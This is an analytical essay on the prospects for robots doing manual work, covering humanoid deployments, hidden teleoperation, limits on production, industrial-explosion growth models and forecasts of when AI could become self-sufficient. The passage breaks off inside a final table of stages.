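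Amazon is also the second-largest private employer in the United States, so its million robots haven't made its workers unnecessary. But the robots could still reduce how many people it hires. According to internal documents reported by the New York Times and cited by The Week, robots might replace about 600,000 jobs in the coming years while sales double. That would marginalise many people economically, even though these robots can't repair a pump.

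Mines offer similar control over the surroundings. Komatsu's driverless haul trucks started work at a Chilean copper mine in 2008, and mines around the world now use well over a thousand driverless trucks. The trucks follow mapped private roads between the diggers and the crushers, and other vehicles carry equipment that reports their positions. Staff in a control room, sometimes hundreds of miles away, supervise the fleet, but mechanics still have to be at the mine for jobs such as changing tyres. Mining companies had driverless trucks in regular service more than a decade before Waymo opened to the public, mainly because they could keep pedestrians off the road.

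The best results on speed come from the same kind of specialised machine. DHL unloads lorries with Stretch, a wheeled robot from Boston Dynamics that has one arm covered in suction cups. Stretch has no fingers, legs or human-like sense of touch, but it can move nearly 600 boxes an hour, almost twice as many as a person. Lee thinks that for most tasks a company can already buy a specialised robot that does 90% of the work more cheaply than a humanoid could, and pay a person to do the rest.

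### Humanoids in factories and warehouses

Humanoids are supposed to do that last 10%, but the ones with regular work have also done narrow jobs. At BMW's plant in South Carolina, Figure's robot loaded sheet metal parts into a welding machine. Figure reports 1,250 hours of work on 30,000 cars, which averages one car every two and a half minutes. Figure's goals were a cycle of 84 seconds, more than 99% of parts placed correctly, and no human intervention during a shift. The average may be slower than the target cycle because the robot spent time waiting for the production line, so it isn't a reliable measure of the robot's speed. A buyer would want to know how often the robot met each goal.

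In a warehouse near Atlanta that handles Spanx clothing, Agility's humanoid robot, Digit, takes baskets off wheeled robots and puts them on a conveyor belt. The warehouse operator, GXO Logistics, signed a multi-year contract for Digit in June 2024, so in this case a customer is paying for useful work. Agility announced in November 2025 that Digit had moved more than 100,000 baskets there. That averages about 200 a day since the contract began, which a person lifting one every 15 seconds could do in under an hour. We can't infer Digit's speed from this average, because the robots may have run for only part of each day, but the best-known commercial humanoid had done little work by then.

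Other companies are removing some of the need for people to attend to humanoids. UBTECH's Walker S2, for example, carries loads on production lines and can change its own battery, according to Scientific American's *Why Humanoid Robots Still Can’t Survive in the Real World*. The article also says people still use Unitree's humanoids mostly for research and demonstrations, which matches what Epoch AI found for humanoids in general.

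Shipments are therefore a poor measure of how much work humanoids do. A robot that a university buys for experiments counts the same as one that works two shifts a day in a warehouse. It would be more useful to know how many hours customers paid for, what a person would have achieved in those hours, and how often somebody had to intervene. The BMW and Spanx figures each cover only part of this.

A robotics specialist interviewed by Nautilus in 2026 said that humanoids still can't tie a shoe or chop vegetables, and that it is very unclear when they will be able to do people's work. The only job the specialist suggested for them was night watchman, which mostly involves walking around. This view may be too pessimistic about robot hands in general, given what Physical Intelligence's robots have done with sandwiches and keys, but those were research demonstrations, and nobody depended on the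 robots' work.

### Hidden human labour

Some robots are also less autonomous than they appear. Remote operators often steer robots that seem autonomous on stage or in marketing videos, according to DigiconAsia's *Academic report reveals hidden human labor in humanoid-robot demos* (2026), which summarises MIT Technology Review's February 2026 investigation *The human work behind humanoid robots is being hidden*.

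Just Tech's *Behind the Curtain* gives an eyewitness account of demonstrations where the organisers hid the operators from the audience. At a robot race, the writer saw two engineers holding up a frame to catch a humanoid if it fell, while two others steered it with a keyboard and a remote control. TechRadar's *Robots in 2026* describes a video of a Tesla Optimus that raised its hands to its head, as if taking off headphones, and then fell over. Its operator had most likely just removed a headset.

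Home robots depend more openly on people. 1X sells its NEO humanoid for $20,000, and when The Week wrote about it in late 2025, the robot needed remote operators to move around. It has an "Expert Mode" for remote workers, according to *MIT Investigation*, another summary of the magazine's article. Open Forum's *The washingbot diaries* mentions a later software update that 1X says will reduce human involvement. Customers can't tell by how much without a count of operator hours per robot.

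People also do a lot of work before a robot reaches its customer. MIT Technology Review's *The gig workers who are training humanoid robots at home* (2026) describes workers in Nigeria, India and Argentina who film themselves doing household chores to train humanoid robots. Unlike steering, this work doesn't have to continue for as long as the robots operate. It could even help robots replace manual workers sooner, perhaps including the people doing the filming.

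Waymo is somewhere between these cases, because its cars need people every day but each agent covers dozens of cars. A humanoid company that went from one operator per robot to one per 43 would remove almost all the labour cost of steering, but it would still need the remaining operators.

### Is self-driving a fair precedent?

People who expect robots to arrive slowly often point to self-driving cars, which companies promised for years before they worked. Rare situations, safety rules and the cost of preparing each new city held the cars back. These obstacles apply to other robots to different degrees.

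Safety is easier to manage for factory robots than for robotaxis. If a factory robot drops a part, someone can pick it up, but a single accident can ruin a robotaxi company. General Motors' Cruise lost its permit after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in 2023, and it eventually closed. Factory owners can also fence off their robots, and they don't need a state's permission to let one use a new corridor. Humanoids that work among people or in homes lose much of this advantage because they can fall on someone.

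Humanoids and robotaxis are more evenly matched in the preparation they need. A factory is smaller and more predictable than a city, but there are far more factories, and each has its own machines and parts. Installing a robot already tends to cost more than buying it. If every plant needs weeks of recordings and adjustments, humanoids could spread about as unevenly as robotaxis have. Models that generalise better would reduce the cost of preparation, and Waymo's faster expansion in 2026 suggests that this cost also falls with experience.

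Rare situations are probably a bigger problem for robots that handle objects than for self-driving cars. A car has to avoid touching anything except the road, while a repair robot has to push, twist and pull objects that may be rusty, slippery or stuck. Scientific American points out that homes and construction sites also vary much more than highways do.

Self-driving companies had two further advantages over humanoid companies. They could collect data from ordinary driving, as Tesla does from its customers' cars, including how drivers used the wheel and pedals. Nobody has comparable data on how people use their hands. They also started with a finished vehicle. Waymo could buy a Jaguar that would run for years and that any garage could service, then concentrate on the sensors and software. Humanoid companies have to develop the body, the control and the repair network together. Brooks recalls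 that Honda started building walking robots in the late 1980s. Nearly four decades later, the first paying customers are using humanoids to move baskets.

The strongest reason to expect less delay this time is that AI has improved. Waymo spent most of its early years without the large pretrained models that robot developers now start from, and Honda had nothing like them. Cotra thinks that cognitive limits held back self-driving cars more than physical ones did, and that the same is true of today's humanoids. If so, better AI could make the wait for robots much shorter than Waymo's. But Waymo's cars were still driving into roadworks in November, even though Waymo now has such models and its sister company, Google DeepMind, has one of the best AI research groups in the world.

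Self-driving is therefore a poor guide to when robots will first do useful work, which they have long done in warehouses and mines. It is a better guide to how long people will have to stay on call afterwards, though robots that do repairs may need that help for longer. A self-driving car can usually stop and wait for advice when it meets a situation it can't handle. But if a robot stops halfway through replacing a cooling pump, the pipe has already been drained, and the servers will overheat unless someone finishes the job.

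## How fast could enough robots be built?

Even if robots could replace the cooling pump on their own, rusted bolts included, somebody would still have to build those robots in large numbers. How long that takes depends on how quickly production can grow and how many robots are needed.

### What factories make now

In April 2026 Epoch AI estimated how many robots the world made in 2025 and how long output was taking to double, based on the trend since 2022.

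| Type | Made in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |

Factories would make about 75 million humanoids in 2031 if output kept doubling every six months, but about 2.4 million if it doubled every ten months, as the output of four-legged robots does. Epoch AI distrusts the faster trend because a very small number is easy to double, and because most buyers want humanoids for research or marketing. It has more confidence in the trend for four-legged robots, which customers already use for inspection and security. Chinese manufacturers sell these for over 90% less than Boston Dynamics does.

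### If everyone suddenly wanted one

Robots that could do most manual work would attract far more buyers than today's humanoids. To estimate how production might respond, Epoch AI looked at what happened when wars suddenly raised demand for complicated goods. American output of fighter planes grew 1.25-fold a year before the Second World War, and then 2.8-fold a year. Annual growth in Soviet tank production rose from 1.32-fold to 1.91-fold. In the cases Epoch AI considers most comparable, the annual growth factor was multiplied by 1.4 to 2.2.

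The result depends on which cases are included. Production of small piloted drones sped up by only about 1.2 times after Russia invaded Ukraine, while American synthetic rubber production went from no growth to growing 4.65-fold a year. Wartime governments could also order carmakers to build tanks, a power that robot buyers don't have over manufacturers. But Epoch AI thinks demand for robots that replace manual workers could exceed demand in any of these cases.

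Suppose the surge came at the end of 2027, when factories might be making 200,000 humanoids a year. Growth at the wartime rates would raise that to 10 to 30 million a year by the end of 2030.

A shortage of factories and parts would probably keep production below that. A new factory takes six to nine months to build in China if rushed, and two years or more in most Western countries, although an American carmaker could convert an existing plant in six to ten months. Making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas. Epoch AI estimates that 40,000 people could build these factories and 40,000 to 120,000 could run them, so labour is unlikely to be the main constraint at this stage.

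The scarcest parts are reducers, the gears between a motor and a joint. Electric motors spin fast but with little turning force, and a reducer lowers the speed and increases the force so that a small motor can lift a heavy limb. The humanoid in Epoch AI's calculation needs six planetary reducers, for joints such as the thighs, and four cycloidal ones, for joints such as the elbows. The world makes about 3 million planetary and 2 million cycloidal reducers a year. Even if all of them went into humanoids, that would be enough for only 500,000 robots a year, about 30 times the output in 2025.

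Manufacturers can raise this limit, because reducers don't require the extreme precision or clean rooms that chips do. Epoch AI thinks reducer output could grow 10- to 30-fold after a surge in demand, enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year. But robots with dexterous hands might each need three or more times as many reducers. Factories could therefore make the most robots by giving them simple hands, which are the worst kind for fastening hidden connectors.

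Epoch AI considers 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million plausible, after allowing for both factories and parts. More than 15 million would require things to go unusually well. These estimates assume that human engineers, managers and workers run everything. They leave out robots that help build robots and superintelligent AI that directs the expansion, both of which could make it faster.

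A much higher estimate, from the LessWrong forum post *How quickly could robots scale up?*, is that converted car factories might be making a billion robots a year in under five years. Starting from the 16,000 humanoids made in 2025, output would have to double about every four months. It would also require about 2,000 times as many planetary and cycloidal reducers as the world makes now. The author accepted a reader's point that robots have more motors and joints per kilogram than cars, and suggested doubling the difficulty to allow for this. Even as a rough estimate, five years looks implausible if people run the expansion.

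### From ten million robots to a billion

The number of robots in use depends on how many are made each year and how long they last. If factories make 10 million robots a year and each lasts four years, the fleet stops growing at 40 million. Keeping a billion such robots in use would require making 250 million a year, nearly three times the number of cars the world makes.

If the robot fleet doubles at a steady pace, growing from 10 million to a billion is a 100-fold increase, which takes log₂(100), or about 6.6, doublings.

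| Doubling time | From 10 million to 100 million | From 10 million to 1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.7 years | 3.3 years |
| 1 year | 3.3 years | 6.6 years |
| 2 years | 6.6 years | 13 years |
| 3 years | 10 years | 20 years |

In Cotra and Lee, Lee expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a working prototype to 100 million or a billion robots that are cheap to run and easy to repair. Production would have to grow fast throughout that time. Cotra asked him to imagine manufacturers making 1,000 fully capable robots one year, 2,000 the next and 4,000 the year after. At that pace, they would have made 100 million in total after about 17 years and a billion after 20. To reach 100 million in ten years, they would have to double output about every seven months.

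Lee therefore differs from more optimistic forecasters largely because he starts with a prototype. Epoch AI's scenario, for example, starts with factories that already make 200,000 humanoids a year and whose owners only need a reason to make more. Lee agrees that costs fall predictably once mass production has begun, but he doubts that anyone can predict when robots will be reliable and easy enough to repair for it to begin.

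Billions of people do physical work, so a billion robots is a sensible target for estimating when machines could replace most manual workers. Self-sufficient AI might need far fewer. Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people sustain today's AI systems. If 30 million is used as an illustration, and each person works about 2,000 hours a year, then about 7 million robots could do the same work by running at human speed day and night, or 8,760 hours a year. If the robots were half as fast and worked 12 hours a day, it would take about 27 million.

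Factories could build either fleet within a few years at the rates Epoch AI considers plausible after a surge. But the starting number is a guess, and a fleet spread over thousands of remote sites would need spare robots, just as remote mines need idle mechanics.

### Robots that build robots

Once robots can do factory work, a larger fleet can build new robots faster. Forethought's research note, by Davidson and Hadshar, describes an "industrial explosion" in three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers, which gives a one-off increase in output. In the second, robots take over the physical work in factories, including those that make robots, and the feedback starts. The third stage is nanotechnology. A whole network of mines, factories and machines would do the copying together, so no single robot would have to copy itself.

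Davidson and Hadshar estimate how fast such a network could double in two ways. One uses the US manufacturing sector, which produced $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment. If all that output had been new buildings and equipment, the stock would have doubled in about two years. Robots could work day and night, which roughly makes up for the cost of labour and the time it takes to build factories. Better management by AI might then cut the doubling time to a year or less.

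Their other method starts with the time a robot takes to pay for itself. They suppose that a $100,000 robot does work worth $240,000 a year, so it pays for itself in five months. But doubling the fleet that fast would require building new factories in weeks. Allowing for this raises the estimated doubling time to between one and two years, and removing the cost of human engineers and managers lowers it to about one year.

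*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses a similar payback time to argue that the robot population could double in months. It treats this as a cautious estimate, because investors could add money to what the robots earn. But money can't immediately buy robots that factories don't have the capacity to make, so payback time alone is a poor guide to how fast the fleet could grow.

A one-year doubling time would be quick by historical standards. The number of robots in the world last took six years to double, while solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have doubled in about two years. Davidson and Hadshar suggest about a year in their main text, but their appendix says that initial real-world doubling times would probably be "on the order of a few years".

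They also expect growth to speed up as robots become easier to make, with the growth rate doubling after every one to five doublings of the fleet. If the fleet took a year to double at first, and this time halved after every three doublings, going from 10 million robots to a billion would take about 4.7 years instead of 6.6. They think the doubling time could eventually fall to days or weeks, since fruit flies can multiply that fast. But making robots requires infrastructure such as steel mills, which fruit flies don't need to reproduce, so this is much weaker evidence than the figures for manufacturing.

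### How fast an automated economy could copy itself

*The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder's 2026 series, replaces these rough estimates with a calculation that covers the whole supply chain. The input-output tables behind his count of tasks show what each industry uses to make its products, such as how many dollars of steel and electricity go into each dollar of cars. Other tables record the equipment and buildings each industry owns and how fast they wear out. Wassily Leontief, the economist who developed this method, used it in 1945 to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950. His projection was accurate to within a couple of percentage points, according to Binder.

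The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how fast an economy could grow if it reinvested everything it made. *Typical properties of optimal growth in the Von Neumann expanding model* defines this maximum as the largest growth factor at which the economy makes at least that many times as much of every good as it uses.

Imagine an economy with no people and two industries, mines and machine factories. It has 100 identical machines that can work in either industry. A machine in a mine produces 20 tonnes of metal a year. A machine in a factory can build two new machines a year, each from 10 tonnes of metal. A tenth of the machines wear out every year.

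| Machines in factories | Machines in mines | New machines the factories could build | New machines there is metal for | Machines after a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 40 | 160 | 130 |
| 50 | 50 | 100 | 100 | 190 |
| 80 | 20 | 160 | 40 | 130 |

Growth is fastest, at 90% a year, when the machines are split evenly between supplying metal and working in the factories. Any other split leaves either metal unused or factories idle for lack of it. If new machines start work as soon as they are finished, instead of waiting for the next year, growth compounds continuously and the number of machines doubles in 0.693 / 0.9 years, or about nine months.

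Binder does the same for 398 industries at once, using this equation:

x = Ax + Dx + gBx

Here x lists what each industry produces in a year. Ax is what industries use up in making other goods, Dx replaces worn-out equipment, and gBx is the new equipment needed for the economy to grow at rate g. A computer finds the growth rate and the mix of industries that make the two sides balance. In the small example, producing one machine a year takes half a machine in a factory and half in a mine. That gives 1 = 0.1 + g, so g is again 0.9.

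Binder then replaces human workers with robots and data centres, which he adds as further kinds of equipment. The table converts his growth rates into doubling times in years. Each row includes everything in the rows above it.

| What the calculation includes | Plants run as they do now | Plants run day and night, with stops for maintenance |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| The cost of robots and computing | 1.2 | 0.9 |
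| More expensive mining and energy | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Construction delays | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Consumption by people, which halves growth | 3.0 | 2.2 |

So if people consume very little of the output, it doubles in roughly a year, or in less than two years with construction delays. Delays matter less than one might expect because builders can start new projects before finishing old ones. If every machine in the small example took two years to enter service, the growth rate g would satisfy e^(−2g) = g + 0.1. The doubling time would rise from nine months to about 22 months, which is still shorter than the two-year delay.

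These figures assume that robots use today's production methods, which companies chose because human workers are expensive. Later in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder considers factories without offices, cheaper equipment that wears out sooner, and some old methods that use more labour and less machinery. A 1947 steel mill might suit a robot economy better than a modern mill, because it needs less equipment per tonne of steel and the extra robot labour would be cheap. With these changes, his central estimate of the doubling time is four to eight months. He calls the changes a grab bag with separate uncertainties, so the shorter estimate is less certain than the one-year figure.

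### Getting there from today's economy

Machinery makes up about 1% of American output today, compared with 17% in Binder's fastest-growing economy. Another part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* calculates how quickly the United States could shift to the fastest-growing mix of industries without cutting anyone's consumption. Machinery and metal production could double within months, but electricity production would take around four years to double, because power stations take so much equipment to build, and about two more years to double again. With plants running day and night, the country would have over 20 million robots after about four years and hundreds of millions after eight.

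The model's timeline starts when machines can do every job, so it leaves out the years when robots can do most repairs but people still have to do the rest.

It also can't show a shortage of one particular part, because each of its industries combines many products. A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* thought that advanced chips might be the main limit. Binder replied that chips are a small share of the equipment the economy needs, but that he hadn't investigated in detail and a larger industry in his tables might be hiding the problem. The model also groups reducers into a much larger category, so it would miss the limit that Epoch AI found by counting parts. The two approaches work best together, because the tables give a pace that the economy could sustain once shortages had eased, and the parts count shows what could cause delays at the start.

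### Repairs

Lee worries mainly about repair, and a reader of *How quickly could robots scale up?* raised the same objection, pointing out that technicians often have to fly in to service automated factory equipment. The author answered that robots would need to last only about three years, and that repair shops for them would become as common as garages. The reader replied that a car driven 20 hours a day would cover about a million miles in three years, compared with 45,000 for a typical American car, and estimated that at that rate maintenance could cost more than twice the price of the machine.

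Higher costs would slow growth, but the economy would still grow very fast. With plants running as they do now, making both robots and computing ten times as expensive raises the economy's doubling time in Binder's model from 1.2 years to 2.1. His article for general readers suggests a smaller effect.

The objection is much stronger if people have to do the repairs. A billion robots that each needed two hours of human repair a week would need 50 million full-time mechanics. A fleet of 10 million would need only 500,000, so the problem might not become obvious until the fleet was large. For the fleet to keep doubling, robots would have to repair each other. Binder assumes that robots could do maintenance faster than human crews, while Lee expects companies to keep people on to fix the robots that break.

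### Materials and energy

Binder finds that mining could become much more expensive without slowing growth much, because it accounts for only about 1% of output. Copper is the most worrying metal. Its ore contained about 2% copper in 1900 and contains about 0.5% today. If the economy were ten times larger, miners would approach grades at which copper atoms are locked inside other minerals, and extracting them could take over 100 times as much energy. Manufacturers could replace copper with aluminium in most wiring, though cables and motors would be somewhat bulkier.

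Oil would run short sooner, because building an economy four times the present size would use up most of what remains. For a fully electric system, Binder estimates doubling times of about 1.4 years for nuclear power and 1.5 years for solar power with four hours of battery storage, compared with 0.9 years for fossil fuels. Binder accepts a reader's point that four hours of storage isn't enough, so the solar figure is too optimistic.

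Binder assumes that each robot draws about one kilowatt, so a billion running continuously would use more than a quarter of the electricity the world now generates, not counting their data centres. That is a lot to add in seven years, but adding it in 20 is plausible.

### Permission and choice

Lee also expects regulation to slow robots down, as it has slowed self-driving cars. Slow permits alone might not make a large difference. The economy Binder models would still double in roughly 1.4 years if construction took about four years, tying up materials in unfinished structures for two years on average. If every country refused permits, growth would slow more, but Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth?* summarises Binder's view that competition makes such restraint unstable. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?* raises the possibility that authoritarian governments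 would have an advantage in industrial growth.

People might also not want that much growth. One reader of Binder's series asked who would buy all the cars if the economy kept doubling. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, so ordinary wants could justify at least three doublings. After that, people would need another reason to pursue growth, such as an arms race. If two countries start out equal and one reinvests everything while the other consumes half, the first will produce about twice as much after two years. A government that feared its neighbour might therefore feel pressure to reinvest more.

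People don't always act on the fear of falling behind, though, and Binder's tables don't cover politics. The person who reposted Moorhouse (2026), an interview with Binder, on the Effective Altruism Forum thought Binder had shown that an industrial explosion was possible but said very little about how likely it was. That seems fair. Binder's calculation is good evidence against the claim that factories and mines couldn't grow that fast, but someone would still have to decide, year after year, to use most of what the machines made to build more machines.

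## When do forecasters expect robots to be good enough and numerous enough?

Binder's model starts on the day machines can do every job, so it can't be used to predict when that day will come. Few people have estimated the date, and their estimates differ by decades.

Cotra wrote in January 2026 that a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and was more likely than not to exist within ten. She thinks that if a plague killed everyone in early 2036, AI systems could probably keep growing and evolving for centuries. In Cotra and Lee, Lee gives a less than 10% chance of a self-sufficient AI population within 20 years. His median is 50 years, and he gives a 10% to 20% chance that it will never happen. He thinks an AI could run a society by instructing people through earpieces at least a decade before robots could replace those people.

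Cotra has also given rough timings for the steps along the way. In Planned Obsolescence, she expects AI to reach adequacy in AI research within a couple of years and parity perhaps a couple of years later. She expects supremacy, when the research would go better without people, within another year, or about 2031. Redwood Research gives mid-2032 as her median for parity in AI production, when the industry, from mines to chip factories, would lose more output without AI than without people. Parity is usually harder to reach than bare self-sufficiency, so this suggests she now expects self-sufficiency well before 2036. Mid-2032 is also little more than a year after her date for supremacy in AI research. These dates are too rough to subtract exactly, but she clearly expects the physical part to go quickly once AI is doing the research.

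Her forecast also allows for tiny self-copying machines, which she finds hard to rule out. Her date for a self-sufficient AI that relies on robots would presumably be somewhat later.

### Roboticists and robot companies

On 1 January 2018, Brooks published dated predictions about robots, self-driving cars and spaceflight, which he promised to check every year until 2050. Most of them give a year before which something won't happen. He predicted that dexterous robot hands wouldn't be generally available before 2030, and hoped they would be by 2040. He also predicted that a robot able to get around almost any American home, with its steps and clutter, wouldn't be on sale before 2030 or affordable before 2035.

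In his latest review, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (2026), Brooks thinks even those dates for the home robot may be too early, because nobody has demonstrated one in a laboratory. He had also predicted that no robot would help elderly people with several physical tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed, before 2028. He now expects such a robot to take much longer, since he hasn't seen one do even one of these tasks reliably.

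*Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* repeats a prediction Brooks made in 2025, that the dexterity of robots in actual use will remain "pathetic compared to human hands beyond 2036". He allows that it may still improve a great deal. Brooks also called it "pure fantasy thinking" to expect, within decades, humanoids that could do people's manual jobs equally well for less money.

Sergey Levine is another leading roboticist and a co-founder of Physical Intelligence. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2025 that his median estimate for when a robot could run a household entirely by itself was about 2030. Levine knows the current methods very well, but his company sells robot models.

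People who sell humanoids or invest in them have made bolder claims. Brooks reported in September 2025 that many of them expected humanoids to do most manual work within two years, and that the more cautious promoters expected a big economic effect within five. The scorecard cites the head of one humanoid company, who said that humanoids would be in 10% of US households by 2030, which would take about 13 million robots. If world output grew smoothly from 200,000 humanoids a year at the end of 2027 to 10 million a year at the end of 2030, the top of the range that Epoch AI considers plausible after a surge in demand, factories would make only about 7.5 million in those three years. The forecast would then fail even if every one of them went to an American home. The company also has an incentive to make optimistic forecasts, because they help it attract customers and investors.

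Some founders are more cautious. Brooks quotes a December 2025 Wall Street Journal article about an industry event where one founder after another played down expectations. Kaan Dogrusoz, who runs Weave Robotics, compared today's humanoids to the Newton, Apple's failed handheld computer of the 1990s. These statements deserve more weight than the optimistic ones because the founders were criticising their own products.

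### Why AGI forecasts often answer a different question

Far more people have forecast AGI than have forecast robots. But definitions of AGI vary, and many leave out physical work. Cotra says that for someone who expects powerful AI within a few years, changing the definition can easily double or triple their median estimate of how long it will take.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026. The panel included AI experts and superforecasters, who have unusually good records at prediction. Assuming AGI arrives before 2100, the experts' median date was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047. The survey's definition of AGI requires an AI to outperform a very good professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, so an AI could meet it without being able to do physical work such as changing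 a cooling pump.

The forecasting website Metaculus has a widely quoted question about the first general AI system. To qualify, the system must use a robot to assemble a detailed model car from written instructions, and must also pass a long conversation test and exams in general knowledge and programming. Assembling the car tests dexterity, but a single laboratory robot could do it without being strong, durable or cheap. People often quote this question alongside a separate Metaculus question about "weakly general" AI, which requires no robotics. In April 2026, Epoch AI and Metaculus released questions about robotics itself, which avoids having to infer robot dates from AGI dates.

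The research group AI Impacts comes closest to asking about physical ability. Since 2016, it has surveyed AI researchers four times about when unaided machines could do every task, which must include physical work such as plumbing, better and more cheaply than human workers. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article in the Hungarian business publication Portfolio, reports the latest results, which AI Impacts collected in December 2024 and published in September 2026. The researchers gave a 50% chance of this happening by 2042, compared with 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023.

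AI Impacts also asked the researchers about occupations instead of tasks. They gave a 50% chance that machines could do every occupation by 2098, 56 years later than for every task. In 2023 the gap was even larger, at 69 years. Such a gap makes little sense, because occupations are made up of tasks, so machines that could do every task could do every occupation.

The people who ran the survey don't know why the gap is so large. Perhaps "task" makes researchers think of something like translating a page, while "occupation" makes them think of a nurse or an electrician. If so, the later date may be closer to their view of physical work. But they may also have been thinking of jobs that people would want a human to do, so we can't tell how much of the 56-year gap comes from doubts about robots.

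Even the date for tasks depends on how researchers are asked and how analysts combine their answers. AI Impacts asks some researchers for the year by which a milestone has a given probability, and others for its probability by a given year. Analysts then fit a curve to each person's answers and combine the curves (Adamczewski, 2024, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*). Suppose three researchers put the chance by 2042 at 90%, 40% and 20%. The average is 50%, so the combined date is 2042, but two of the three think it will probably take longer.

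Survey results also depend on who takes part. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that such surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about their field. But Portfolio reports that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less. A more basic problem for forecasts about robots is that AI Impacts invited people who had published at any of five general AI conferences or in one machine-learning journal, none of which specialises in robotics. Only about 10% of the people it contacted replied.

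The survey also leaves out the time it takes to build the machines. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) reports that the question about tasks came with the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption." So 2042 is when somebody could build machines that do everything, and most people might still have their jobs then. If Lee is right that getting from a good prototype to a huge fleet takes 10 to 20 years, those machines would become numerous between 2052 and 2062.

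The table below puts the estimates together.

| Who | When | What they forecast | Estimate | Does it assume AGI comes first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | January 2026 | Self-sufficient AI | Possible within 5 years, more likely than not within 10 | No, but expects large gains in AI's intelligence |
| Cotra, according to Redwood Research | 2026 | Parity in AI production | Median mid-2032 | No, but expects AI to take over AI research first |
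| Lee | 2026 | Self-sufficient AI | Under 10% within 20 years, median 50 years, 10–20% never | No |
| Brooks | 2018 | Dexterous robot hands generally available | Not before 2030; he hopes by 2040 | No |
| Brooks | 2025 | Robots at work with hands anything like ours | After 2036 | No |
| Levine | 2025 | A robot that runs a household | Median about 2030 | No |
| Head of a humanoid company | By the end of 2025 | Humanoids in 10% of US homes | By 2030 | No |
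| Epoch AI | April 2026 | 5–10 million humanoids made a year | Plausible by the end of 2030 | No, but assumes robots become very useful by the end of 2027 |
| AI researchers surveyed by AI Impacts | December 2024 | Machines able to do every task | 50% by 2042 | The milestone includes AGI |
| The same researchers | December 2024 | Machines able to do every occupation | 50% by 2098 | The milestone includes AGI |
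| Experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute | Spring 2026 | AGI for mainly non-physical work | Median 2050, if before 2100 | This is a forecast of AGI itself |

The two surveys seem to contradict each other. One group expects machines to do everything, including physical work, by 2042, while the other doesn't expect them to do even the non-physical part until 2050. The groups contain different people and the second definition sets a higher standard of quality, but we can still learn little about robots from survey dates that put the broader achievement first.

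### How earlier forecasts turned out

In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. He was wrong about both mental and physical work. Since then, forecasts for the two have tended to err in opposite directions.

AI Impacts' first survey, in 2016, asked when AI would be able to do particular tasks. We can now check some of the answers.

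| Task | Year of 50% chance, as forecast in 2016 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Write a high-school history essay that gets a good grade | 2026 | Chatbots could do this by about 2023 |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a clothes-shop employee | About 2022 | Robots fold many kinds of clothes, but no published result shows one matching a shop worker on both speed and quality |
| Assemble any LEGO set, using general-purpose robot hardware | About 2025 | Nobody seems to have shown this |
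| Drive a truck | 2027 | A few companies have tested or run driverless trucks on selected routes |

AI managed the essay earlier than the researchers expected, but two of the three physical tasks are late. These are too few tasks to support a precise correction to the forecasts, and the researchers weren't absurdly wrong about laundry, since a robot that folds clothes slowly can already do most of what they forecast. In the 2023 survey, they expected most of the tasks on the list to be feasible within ten years, with wiring a new house among the few exceptions. The forecast date for wiring hasn't arrived yet, but placing it later than most other tasks looks sensible because robots have trouble with cables.

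The forecast date for AI that can do every task has only moved earlier, by 19 years between the first survey and the latest. If the researchers had been well calibrated, we would expect some rounds to move the date back, so they were probably underestimating AI in general. We can reasonably correct for this by expecting good AI before 2042, and correct for the record on laundry and LEGO by expecting good robots later than forecast. Together, these corrections imply a longer gap between AI that can do remote work and robots that can do manual work than the survey suggests.

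People who work with robots have also been too optimistic. In a 1998 talk, six years after his students started building their first humanoid, Brooks showed a slide with what he says is much the same sales pitch that humanoid companies use now.

Brooks thinks his 2018 predictions have held up well but were slightly too optimistic overall. Their format makes them hard to get wrong, because if he says something won't happen before 2028, he is right whether it happens in 2029 or never. His predictions that something will happen by a certain date are a better test. He expected tourists to be taking suborbital flights more than once a week by 2026, which won't happen. He also expected a large city to ban human drivers from some of its streets by 2031, and he now considers that prediction in "grave danger".

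Brooks has been too pessimistic as well. He didn't foresee how often SpaceX would launch its Falcon 9 rocket. Total launches rose from 46 to 582 in eight years, an average increase of 38% a year. He also predicted that, before 2032, no American city would have a driverless taxi service that let riders choose where to be picked up and dropped off, even within a limited area. Waymo's service is already close to that. Brooks doesn't count services like Waymo's as fully driverless, because remote helpers can intervene. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, he adds that a Waymo car recently failed to take him to his house, even after 20 minutes with customer support.

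Brooks's standard is the right one for judging whether people are still needed, though it is a generous way to grade his own forecasts, since most passengers would say that the car drove itself. He notes that Waymo pays gig workers about $20 a time for small jobs such as closing a door that a passenger left open. Sidewalk delivery robots similarly need someone to load the food and a remote operator on call.

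### Adding up the stages

A forecast of self-sufficient AI covers several achievements, and people who agree about one may disagree about the others. The table below splits the work into five stages, starting in late 2026, and gives a fast and a slow duration in years for each. The durations are illustrative, but most are based on forecasts or records described earlier.

| Stage | Fast | Slow | Total if only this stage is slow |
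|---|---|---|---|
| Control good enough for most physical tasks | 4 | 10 | 16 |
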